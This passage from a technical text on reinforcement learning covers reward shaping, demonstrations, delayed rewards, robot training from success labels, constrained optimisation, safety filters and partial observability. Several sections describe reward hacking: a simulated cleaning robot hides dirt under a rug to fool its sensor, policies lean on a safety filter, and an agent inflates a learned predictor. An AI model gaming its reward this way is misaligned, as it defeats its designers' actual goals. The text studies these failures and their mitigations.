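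Leaving out the adjustment at the end can make training favour a worse policy. Suppose one policy walks to a locked door one step from the goal and waits there, for a true return of 0. Another takes a detour that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise runs out of time 60 steps away, for an average true return of 5. Without the adjustment, the first policy scores −1 + 20 = 19. The detour scores 30 when it succeeds and −40 when it fails, an average of −5, so training would favour the locked door. With the adjustment, the locked door scores 20 and the detour averages 25, which preserves the difference of 5 in their true returns.

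The proof therefore requires that the potential depend only on the state, that the bonus use the same discount factor as the return, and that the potential be zero at every ending, including a timeout. If runs never end, a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential can replace the last condition. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added bonus risks making a worse policy optimal if the designer knows nothing more about the task. The target-speed reward that taught simulated cars to sit through green lights had one of these other forms, because it rewarded a car for every step it spent in a state, whereas a potential-based bonus rewards only reaching that state.

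A designer who does know the task can change the reward in more ways without changing which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes the full set of such changes for a given task. Other researchers have extended the original formula. Roy describes potentials that also depend on the action or change over time, and a method that turns any hint into a potential by first learning to predict the hint's future total.

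### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance leads the agent to the wall. The route around it is still optimal, but the agent loses potential on every step away from the wall, and with limited data it may never find that route.

Even a sensible potential may work badly, because the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates of the returns from its actions and on the task's own rewards, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) show. Suppose an agent initially estimates every return as 0, stands 50 steps from the goal and uses γ = 0.99. With minus the distance as potential, a step towards the goal earns 1.49, but standing still also earns 0.50, so it looks better than any action the agent hasn't tried. Adding 100 to the potential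 of every state except terminal states lowers both bonuses by 1. A step forward then earns 0.49 and standing still earns −0.50, so only progress looks better than the untried actions. Müller and Kudenko derive how such a shift can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences the potential expresses.

The theorem also applies when the original reward is wrong, so shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under that reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the proxy reward came from a sensor that counted the cell as clean in either case. Osei added potential-based shaping that used the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying some,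 to the bin. After 500 episodes, the sensor counted 23 clean cells, but the robot had covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing to the bin. The experiment used one small environment with a single layout, but the theorem predicts this kind of result, because shaping helps an agent optimize the proxy without correcting it.

### Starting from demonstrations

A person who can do the task can spare the agent most of the search. The designer records demonstrations, often by having somebody steer the robot remotely, and trains a first policy to imitate them. The agent then practises and learns from the ordinary reward. In the ten-choice task, a policy that gets each choice right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its attempts. That is still poor performance, but the agent succeeds often enough to learn from the reward. Raising the accuracy of each choice to 99% brings the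 success rate to about 90%.

Imitation alone tends to stall below that level because errors compound. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. The agent also needs to practise, but while practising it can lose what it learned from the demonstrations. Osei kept demonstrations of honest cleaning in the same memory as the robot's other experience, and the newer experience gradually overwrote them. Performance fell back towards that of the agent that hid the dirt. In the final version, which also penalized hiding dirt and failing to deliver it, the demonstrations had a separate, protected memory and supplied half of every training batch. The robot then delivered two of the four patches and covered none.

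The method assumes that someone can perform the task and that the agent can observe what the demonstrator reacted to. A car without a camera in the cabin learns nothing useful from a driver who slows down because a passenger looks ill.

### Learning from the goals it reached by accident

Some tasks have many possible goals, such as pushing a block to any chosen spot on a table. An agent can learn from failures at these tasks through *hindsight relabelling*, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. The policy receives the goal as part of its input. If a robot aims for the left corner and the block ends up in the middle, the algorithm stores the attempt with a reward of zero. It also stores a second copy with the goal changed to "middle" and the reward recalculated, so that the same movements count as a success. Training on both copies teaches the robot how to push the block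 to the middle. Over many attempts, it learns how its pushes relate to where the block stops, and eventually it can push the block to the left corner too.

Relabelling requires a program that can score any trajectory against any goal, and a learning algorithm that can use experience gathered for a different purpose. The goals reached by accident also have to resemble the ones that matter. A robot that never lifts the block learns a lot about sliding it but nothing about stacking. Relabelling can also weaken the specification. If the only test is whether the cup is in the middle, a push that moves it there but spills the coffee is stored as a complete success.

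### How much a late reward hurts

The harm from delay depends on the task and on what is delayed. In their test suite of simulated bodies, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed the agent's actions or observations by up to 20 steps, and its rewards by up to 100. Delaying actions hurt performance about as much as delaying observations. Delaying rewards generally did much less harm. On the cart-pole and the two simpler walkers, performance dropped significantly only when the reward delay approached 100 steps, but the humanoid's performance fell quickly.

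Their explanation is that a late reward can still be credited to the action that earned it, though that action is harder to identify with the humanoid, while late observations and actions make every correction out of date. However, the rewards in these tasks arrive at every step, all late by the same amount. A steady walker does much the same thing now as it did 50 steps ago, so an old reward still roughly applies to its current stride. The result is encouraging for systems with a slow but regular signal, but it is little evidence about tasks that give a single reward at the end, after fifteen minutes.

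### Redistributing the return

For such tasks, an algorithm can move the reward to an earlier time. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to predict the final return from the trajectory so far. The agent's reward at each step is then the change in that prediction.

In the espresso example, let success be worth 1. The prediction starts at 0.5 and stays there while the robot grinds the coffee. When the robot grasps the portafilter badly, the prediction drops to 0.1, and after the failed insertion it reaches 0. The redistributed rewards are 0.5 at the start, 0 for grinding, −0.4 for the grasp and −0.1 for the insertion. They add up to 0, the true return, but most of the penalty falls on the grasp. If the grasp had been good, the prediction might have risen to 0.9, and the robot would have received a reward of 0.4 immediately.

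The differences telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so each trajectory's total reward stays the same. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the new task is guaranteed to have the same optimal policy as the old one, and that the method improved results on Atari games with long delays. The guarantee requires adding any remaining prediction error to the reward at the end of the trajectory. Without this correction, the reward depends only on the predictions, and the agent can increase it by causing the predictor to overestimate the return.

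RUDDER doesn't solve sparsity. Its predictor needs examples of both successes and failures to learn to tell them apart, so if a robot has never made an espresso, there is no reward to redistribute. The agent also needs the same information about the past that the predictor uses. Otherwise, the same situation will seem to give different rewards for no apparent reason.

### Early signs of a late outcome

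Sometimes the outcome is weeks away, and waiting for it would make learning very slow. A reading service may want people to finish the books it recommends, but it knows within a day whether they opened them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by Mann and colleagues to split the prediction in such cases. One way is to use recent data to estimate how likely people are to open each recommended book, and older data to estimate how often people who open a book go on to finish it. Multiplying the two gives an estimate for a new book long before anyone has finished it.

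The calculation assumes that the early sign means the same thing whatever caused it. Suppose 25% of people in past data who opened a book at once finished it, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Book A has a sensational title, and book B has a plain one.

| | Book A | Book B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who open it within a day | 40% | 20% |
| Predicted share of all users who finish | 10.6% | 5.8% |
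| Openers who really finish | 5% | 25% |
| Real share of all users who finish | 2.6% | 5.8% |

The predicted value for A is almost twice that for B, although B does more than twice as well. An agent trained on the prediction will look for more books like A, and the more of them it finds, the less reliably opening a book predicts finishing it. A poor early measure of a late outcome therefore makes the reward underspecified again, even though the designer named the right goal. The same problem can arise in medicine when a laboratory value stands in for survival. The remedy is to keep collecting late outcomes and re-estimate their relationship to the early measure for each kind of recommendation. This takes weeks, but the agent can keep learning in the meantime.

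### Robots that learn from success labels

Recent work on robots combines several of these methods. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso with two robot arms. It is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *π\*0.6*. The tasks take 5 to 15 minutes and the arms receive 50 commands a second, so a single verdict at the end covers at least 15,000 commands.

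The verdict comes from people. After each attempt, an annotator checks it against criteria for the task, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and labels it a success or a failure. The reward follows from the label and the time:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{on every other step} \end{cases}$$

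The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large enough that the agent never gains reward by failing early, unlike the car that crashes to avoid further step penalties.

A second network, the *value function*, handles credit assignment. It learns to predict the return from what the robot currently sees, which on the way to a success is minus the number of steps still to go. Comparing its predictions before and after a short stretch of movement gives the *advantage* of that stretch:

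$$A = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the predicted return from observation $o_t$, and $N$ is the length of the stretch. Suppose the prediction is −600 before the robot grasps the portafilter. If it is −550 fifty steps later, the advantage is −50 − 550 + 600 = 0, and the robot is on schedule. If a bad grasp instead lowers the prediction to −900 by then, the advantage is −350, long before the insertion fails. The expression is a shaped reward with the value function as its potential.

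The team converts the advantage into a short text label instead of using it as a reward. During training, the policy receives as input a label stating whether each movement's advantage exceeded a threshold. It learns from both good and bad movements, and in deployment it always receives the label for a good one.

The method relies mostly on people to solve the search problem. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then on more demonstrations for each new task. Then the robot practises, sometimes with an operator who watches and takes over when it goes wrong. Training treats all of these corrections as good, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that interruptions can disrupt the robot. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts teach it speed and consistency.

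Practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and varied laundry, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. People still had to label the attempts and reset the scene after each one, and the method explores only through the policy's random variation and through operators' corrections.

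Another experiment shows how much the learned behaviour depends on the annotator's criteria. The team placed T-shirts so that the earlier policy often folded them wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. A looser criterion would have given the robot no incentive to position the collar this way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met the standard 97% of the time.

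A smaller-scale successor, *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, March 2026), leaves the large model unchanged and trains two small networks beside it, one to adjust its proposed movements and one to predict their return. A supervisor labels each attempt 1 or 0 at the end. The small networks choose short sequences of actions instead of single ones, so the reward has to be traced back through fewer decisions. If each decision covers ten steps, an attempt of 200 steps contains only 20 decisions. A penalty for straying from the large model's proposal keeps the search close to movements that already nearly work.

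This raised the success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that plugging in an Ethernet cable took a median of 66 time steps after training, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for a human steering the robot. The training used 15 minutes of robot data and took two hours including resets. The large model already brought the plug to within millimetres of the socket, which blind search could not have found in that time.

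The company has since made its newer models available to other robot builders. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a simpler routine for these builders, in which they collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next. This routine has no reward formula, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure.

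## Setting safety limits

A robot that makes espresso quickly and well may still scald a customer now and then. To prevent this, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for every scald. The harm then becomes one more term in a weighted sum, and the designer chooses its weight but learns only after training how many scalds result. Alternatively, the designer can set a constraint that the robot must maximise the return while keeping scalds below a given number. Training then has to find the weight that keeps scalds below that limit.

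Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints wherever a requirement is not negotiable, but accept penalties for soft preferences. One of their reasons is that finding a suitable penalty weight took them seven full training runs when they removed half the parameters of a neural network, whereas a constrained method can do this in one. Another is accountability, since lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, while anyone can see and contest a limit being raised from one scald per thousand cups to five.

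### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model adds one or more *cost functions* to the Markov decision process. A cost function gives each step a number, just as the reward function does: for example, 1 if a robot arm presses harder than its force limit and 0 otherwise. Each cost has a *budget*, and the optimal policy solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le d_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

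Here $C_k(\pi)$ is the expected cost of type $k$ under policy $\pi$, and $d_k$ is its budget. The designer can add up the cost over a trajectory, average it per step, or discount it. Discounting is risky for safety because it gives very little weight to a collision far in the future.

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The fast one gets a reward of 10 per trip with 4 units of risk, the slow one gets a reward of 4 with no risk, and the limit on average risk is 1 unit per trip. With a fixed penalty λ per unit of risk, the fast policy scores 10 − 4λ and the slow one scores 4, so they tie at λ = 1.5. Any lower penalty selects the fast policy, which has four times the allowed risk, and any higher penalty selects the slow policy, which uses none of it. The best result within the limit comes from driving fast on a random quarter of trips, which gives an average reward of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75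 × 4 = 5.5 and an average risk of 1. No fixed penalty singles out this mixture, because at λ = 1.5 every mixture of the two policies scores 4.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example that involves no danger. A patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in the area between them. The agent can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available in each place, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards forces it to.

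### What a fixed weight did in the test suite

The test suite of simulated bodies includes safety limits for each task. In the cart-pole task, the cart must stay within a stretch of track and not accelerate too hard, and the pole must not swing too fast when it is nearly upright. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first counted how often agents broke these limits when nothing in the reward discouraged it. They then trained agents on their mixture of the task reward and a reward for satisfying the limits, varying the weight α on the limits.

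As α rose, the agents soon began to respect the limits, but too high a value quickly ruined their performance on the task. The formula makes this likely because a cart that never moves, with its pole hanging straight down, satisfies all three limits at every step. The count also lets an agent make up for breaking one limit by keeping the other two. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the mixture naive and recommend reporting each component separately, so that operators can see which compromise they are getting.

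### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. For a single constraint, it combines return and cost in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, the *multiplier*. The method then measures the cost and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

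The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations that rises while the cost exceeds the budget and can fall once the policy keeps the cost below it.

For the delivery robot, suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.2. The robot drives fast and exceeds its budget by 3, so λ rises by 0.6 a round, to 0.6, 1.2 and then 1.8. At 1.8 the slow policy scores higher, so the robot switches to it and is 1 under budget. λ then falls by 0.2 a round, to 1.6 and then 1.4, where the fast policy scores higher again. From then on, the robot alternates one fast round with three slow ones, for an average return of 5.5 and an average cost of 1.

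Although the average over rounds is right, no single round has the right policy, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either the fast one or the slow one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that a system that keeps updating its multipliers satisfies its constraints in the long run and comes close to the best possible return, even though its policy may never settle. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement with a margin, that rewards are bounded and that each round's measurements are unbiased. Their remedy is to give the agent λ as an input and keep updating λ after deployment.

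In practice the penalty multiplier also lags behind the behaviour, so costs can rise too far above their limits or fall too far below them. *CSPO* (2026) reports this problem in PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the widely used learning algorithm PPO. A high starting multiplier often produced overly cautious policies, and a low one could lead to long periods of violation or to oscillating costs. Engineers can damp the swings with a standard PID controller, which responds to the size and trend of an error as well as its accumulated total. The controller also needs careful tuning when several constraints interact. In a test in *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of settings kept costs fairly steady at their limits.

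Ramirez and colleagues found the multiplier's step size easy to choose, but they tested it on a simple classification task. Reinforcement learning estimates costs from a limited number of noisy trajectories, which probably explains some of the difference. The multiplier can still stabilize when training on a real robot. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), where the constraint kept the robot's policy close to human corrections, the average multiplier rose above 1 early in training and then settled at about 0.3.

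### Rare disasters within an average budget

A budget of 1 unit of expected harm per trip allows a policy that causes no harm on 99 trips and 100 units on the hundredth. That may be acceptable when the harm is scratched paint, but not when it is deaths. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object to expected budgets because such budgets permit rare catastrophes on individual trajectories.

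One reply is to limit the probability that a trajectory contains any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that a budget on the expected number of unsafe steps can enforce such a limit. If the budget is 0.01 unsafe steps per trajectory, at most 1% of trajectories contain an unsafe step. But the budget may also exclude policies that meet the limit. A robot that enters a forbidden zone on 1% of its trips and stays for 50 steps each time meets the 1% limit, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per trip, which exceeds the budget. Mestres and colleagues used a budget anyway because learning tended to stall when each trajectory gave only a single pass-or-fail signal, probably because that signal was so sparse.

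*Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In the hundred trips above, the worst five have an average cost of 20, so the policy exceeds a limit of 1 on this measure. However, the estimate uses only five trips, and a disaster that happens once in ten thousand trips will probably not be among them.

A stricter option is to set the cost budget to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, the expected cost is zero only if violations have probability zero. Agents often struggle to meet this limit while still doing something useful. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in finite environments.

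Designers can also set a limit for every state, using a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The penalty for a hazard can then also affect safe states nearby. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier does.

### Filters that block unsafe actions

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the machine and replaces dangerous actions before the machine carries them out. One common design uses a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the boundary. For a robot near a wall, $h$ can be the remaining distance. The filter allows an action only if

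$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - a)\, h(s_t)$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $a$ = 0.1, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach by at most 20 centimetres in the next step, then by 18, then by 16.2, so it never reaches the wall. If the policy proposes 50 centimetres, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action, which is 20.

Momentum makes a machine harder to protect. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) point out in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that a robot coasting towards an obstacle may have no available acceleration that satisfies the safety filter's condition. The filter therefore has to intervene before the robot reaches that state.

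Another design relies on a backup controller that brings the robot to a stop. Before each action, the filter simulates that action followed by the backup. If the simulated robot stops safely, the real one may carry out the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Oh and colleagues tested this in two simulated driving tasks with five random seeds each and recorded no violations during training. The agents earned at least as much reward as one trained without a filter and one trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that tries to keep the policy within its constraints at every update. A filter that used a neural network to predict which states were safe allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with CPO or without a filter.

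Their theorem explains the good returns by showing that an agent that trains with a perfect filter and keeps using it can do as well as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside that set and that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time. Standard methods for computing such a filter become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, so larger systems need approximations. Because *FAITH* (2026) learns its filter, it states that its theorem does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller. Even an exact filter guarantees safety only under the conditions its designers assumed. Outside those conditions it keeps acting without any guarantee, as *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for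 End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes.

Filters may still be worthwhile even if they can't completely guarantee safety. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a filter substantially reduced constraint violations on a seven-joint arm and a 19-joint humanoid without measurably reducing normal performance.

### Safety during learning and afterwards

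A method can produce a safe policy after thousands of collisions during training. The collisions are harmless in a simulator, but not if the agent learns on a hospital ward or a factory floor. Guarantees for the learning period and for the finished policy therefore need to be checked separately.

| Method | While learning | Finished policy | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No guarantee | No guarantee | None |
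| Lagrangian method | Violations occur while the price adjusts | Long-run average cost within budget, if the multiplier keeps updating | A policy with room to spare; bounded rewards; unbiased measurements |
| Constrained updates (Mestres and colleagues) | Expected cost stays near the budget with high probability | The same | A safe first policy; small updates; many trajectories per update |
| Perfect filter, kept in use | No violations | No violations | A safe start; unchanging dynamics |
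| Perfect filter, removed after training | No violations | No guarantee | A safe start; unchanging dynamics |

Mestres and colleagues choose each update to be as close as possible to the direction that most improves the return, while keeping the estimated cost under control. They trained policies for a humanoid and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the physical robots without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

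In simulation, the humanoid had to squat while keeping its hips at least 40 centimetres off the ground. The new method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it performed better than CPO and very similarly to PPO-Lagrangian. A fixed penalty did about as well as the new method, but only with the right weight, which varied greatly from task to task. On the drone task, raising the penalties made ordinary training unstable. The experiments used fewer trajectories and larger updates than the theory requires, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover their results.

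### How an agent comes to lean on its filter

If a filter stops a robot just short of a wall, a policy that brakes by itself and one that drives at the wall at full speed may produce the same movements and earn the same reward. Training then doesn't favor the policy that brakes, so the filter makes the reward underspecified in a new way. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warned in 2020 of degenerate policies that "lazily rely on the watchdog".

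In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how much a policy depended on the safety filter it was trained with, using 1,000 random test layouts in a simulated navigation task. The policy reached its goal in 98.8% of the layouts with the filter on and in 38.7% with it off. A policy trained and tested without a filter, which had learned from its own collisions, reached the goal in 51.4%.

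They then subtracted a penalty whenever the policy proposed an unsafe action, even though the filter blocked it. Policies trained this way succeeded in 92.7% of layouts with the filter off. Policies trained and tested with the penalty but no filter succeeded in 91.9%, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. On a physical humanoid without a filter, a policy trained with the filter and penalty avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained with neither stumbled on the steps.

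Robots can depend more heavily on the filter when several train together. Gadipudi and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, to train teams of three robots behind a shared filter. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. A penalty like that of Yang and colleagues helped less than it did in the single-robot task. With the penalty, robots with momentum still collided in 23% to 67% of episodes, depending on the scene and what the robots could observe.

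Their remedy has two parts. The agent learns from the actions the filter carried out instead of the agent's own proposals, which reduced collisions to 8.0%. Because the filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data, the agent also learns to imitate the filter's response in invented ones. With both parts, the three robots had no collisions in simulation. In 17 of 18 flights with up to five real drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

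The simpler solution is to leave the filter on during deployment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats a policy's dependence on the filter as harmless if the filter stays on, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains and deploys each policy with the same filter so that the policy learns to avoid needless interventions. The filter must then work for as long as the system runs, which requires reliable sensors and enough computing time at every step.

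### Limits are hand-written too

In the cleaning-robot study of October 2026, Osei wrote a cost function after seeing the first robot hide dirt under the rug. The function added 1 for covering a patch of dirt and 1 for ending a run with undelivered dirt on board, and Osei multiplied the total by a fixed weight of 2. Hiding a patch therefore gained the robot 1 from the sensor but lost it 2. The second robot stopped hiding dirt, but its sensor counted 23 clean cells, the same number as the first robot's.

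The paper calls this a constrained method, but its fixed weight makes it a penalty. The second robot also had demonstrations to learn from and 800 training episodes instead of 500, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost.

Osei proves that, in this small world, the number of patches that vanish from the sensor's view equals the number delivered plus the total cost. A hard cap on the cost would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor score, but Osei did not test one. For the second robot, three patches vanished, two reached the bin and the cost was 1, so it was still carrying a patch when time ran out, although Osei describes such abandonment as eliminated. The first robot's figures are slightly inconsistent, because Osei reports a gain of only two patches for it even though both robots finished at 23.

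The identity holds because Osei built the environment and could list every way of fooling the sensor. A household robot could also push dirt under the sofa or park in front of the camera, and this cost function would assign zero cost to either action.

Sometimes the operators know what to limit but not how strictly. A *budgeted* decision process trains one policy that takes the limit, or budget, as an input. For the delivery robot, a budget $b$ between 0 and 4 allows a return of 4 + 1.5$b$, so the operators can see how much return each extra unit of risk would add before they choose a budget. Someone still has to specify which quantity to limit.

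Unstated safety limits are seldom evident from operating logs because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe, the logs are likely to contain very few violations. If a plant exceeds a safe pressure once in 10,000 hours on average, a 2,000-hour log has about an 82% chance of containing no such event. Neither a designer nor a learning algorithm could then tell from the log whether the plant has a pressure limit or what it is.

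## Acting on incomplete and changing information

A limit on pressure protects a plant only if the controller can determine the pressure. Many controllers must infer such quantities from sensors that are noisy, broken or in the wrong place. The plant also changes over time. For example, a pump that worked well in spring may be losing power by autumn. Missing information also affects the reward, because a program can compute a reward only from the available measurements.

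### Beliefs about a hidden state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent observes the state. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), it instead receives an observation $o$, which has probability $\omega(o \mid s)$ when the true state is $s$. The state still changes according to $p$ and determines the reward.

An agent that knows $p$ and ω can work with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state the system might be in. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, give the standard rule for updating it after an action and a new observation:

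$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \omega(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum predicts how likely each state is after the action, and ω then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. The ∝ sign means the agent still has to scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a pump has a 1% chance of being faulty on a given morning. An alarm sounds for 90% of faulty pumps and 5% of healthy ones. The chance that the pump is faulty and the alarm sounds is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the chance that the pump is healthy and the alarm sounds is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. Most alarms are false because healthy pumps are much more common than faulty ones.

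Running a faulty pump costs 100, while an inspection costs 10 and prevents that loss. Without an alarm system, running the pump uninspected has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than the cost of inspecting it. After an alarm, the expected cost rises to about 15, so inspecting is the better choice. If the alarm does not sound, the probability of a fault drops to about 0.1% and the expected cost to about 0.1. An agent that inspects only after alarms has an average cost of 0.69 per morning, including the faults it misses, compared with 1 for an agent that has no alarm and never inspects.

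The calculation averages the reward over the belief:

$$r_b(b, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, r(s, a)$$

If the agent treats the belief as its state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and any policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the POMDP. Such a policy will sometimes give up immediate reward to gain information. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, give the example of a clinician who can order an invasive test that reveals a patient's condition or a safer one that reveals less. In their model, each action has some chance of revealing the full state. Until the state is revealed again, the last state the agent saw and the actions it has taken since contain everything it knows about the current state.

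Most problems lack such convenient structure, and Ryabchenko and Mou note that POMDPs in general are intractable. A plant with 30 components, each either working or broken, has over a billion possible states, and a full belief needs a probability for each one. The designer also has to know how often each sensor is wrong. Practical systems therefore usually give the agent some form of memory and let it learn what to infer.

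### Memory as a substitute

The simplest memory is a stack of recent observations. A single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games from the screen, received the last four frames together. A stack drops all older observations. A *recurrent network* can keep information for longer by passing a set of numbers from each step to the next, but it has to learn from the reward what to store in them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a recurrent version of DQN that did as well as the original on Atari games with only one frame at a time.

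Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small world of three rooms joined by a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in. If it checks one of the two rooms and finds no cookie, it has to remember this to conclude that the cookie is in the other.

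A reward machine, the diagram of stages that tracks progress through a task, can supply this memory. The team's algorithm looks for a machine whose current stage helps to predict the next observation. For the cookie world, a machine with four stages does this perfectly: no cookie, a cookie somewhere, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. The smallest machine that reproduces the cookie reward would be no use, because it only has to register when the cookie is eaten. Agents that learned predictive machines from experience significantly outperformed three standard algorithms with recurrent networks on three simulated tasks. However, the designer has to provide detectors for the relevant events, such as pressing the button, and must therefore already know roughly what is worth remembering.

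### Late commands and faulty sensors

An agent benefits from remembering its own actions when controls respond slowly. Suppose a room is two degrees too cold, and each heating command warms it by one degree, three steps later. An agent that looks only at the thermometer sends a command at each of the first three steps because the temperature has not changed. It sends a fourth when the first degree arrives, and the room ends up two degrees too warm. If the state also includes the commands that have not yet taken effect, the agent can learn to send two and wait. If observations are also three steps late, the agent needs to remember its last six commands. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite earlier work that added recent history to a robot vehicle's state because its brakes were slow.

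The standard agents in their test suite lacked this adaptation, which helps explain why late actions and observations hurt them so much. Sensor faults also significantly reduced the agents' final performance, whether a sensor stuck at its last value or dropped out and sent a default value. In the hardest combined setting, each sensor had a 10% chance per step of sticking for ten steps, so it was stuck roughly half the time. Adding variables that contained only noise did little lasting harm to performance on three of the four bodies, because the agents learned to ignore them, which is easier than handling a sensor that is usually right but sometimes fails.

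Stuck sensors also make it hard to keep beliefs accurate. In the pump example, a second, independent alarm would raise the probability of a fault from 15% to about 77%. But if the alarm is stuck, the second signal adds no information, and an agent that treats it as independent evidence becomes far too confident that the pump is faulty. To avoid this error, the model needs to include the sensor's condition as a hidden state, along with the pump's.

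### When the system itself changes

A slow drift in a hidden variable looks to the agent like a change in how the environment works. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took policies that had learned to control undisturbed systems and changed one physical property, such as the length of the pole that a cart balances. Many of the policies failed completely. Moving a policy from a simulator to a machine with slightly different friction or weight can cause the same failure.

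Three methods prepare an agent for this. *Domain randomisation* varies the properties of the simulator during training, so that the agent learns a policy with a good average result. *System identification* trains a policy that first works out what kind of system it is controlling and then adapts. *Robust optimisation* chooses the policy with the best result in the worst case:

$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}^{p}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big]$$

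Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the *uncertainty set*, the possible dynamics the designer wants to guard against, and inf stands for the lowest value over that set.

The methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a delivery robot works on floors that are dry 90% of the time and wet 10% of the time, and testing its brakes at the start of a trip reduces its reward by 1.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average | Worst case |
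|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −20 | 7.0 | −20 |
| Always slow | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 |
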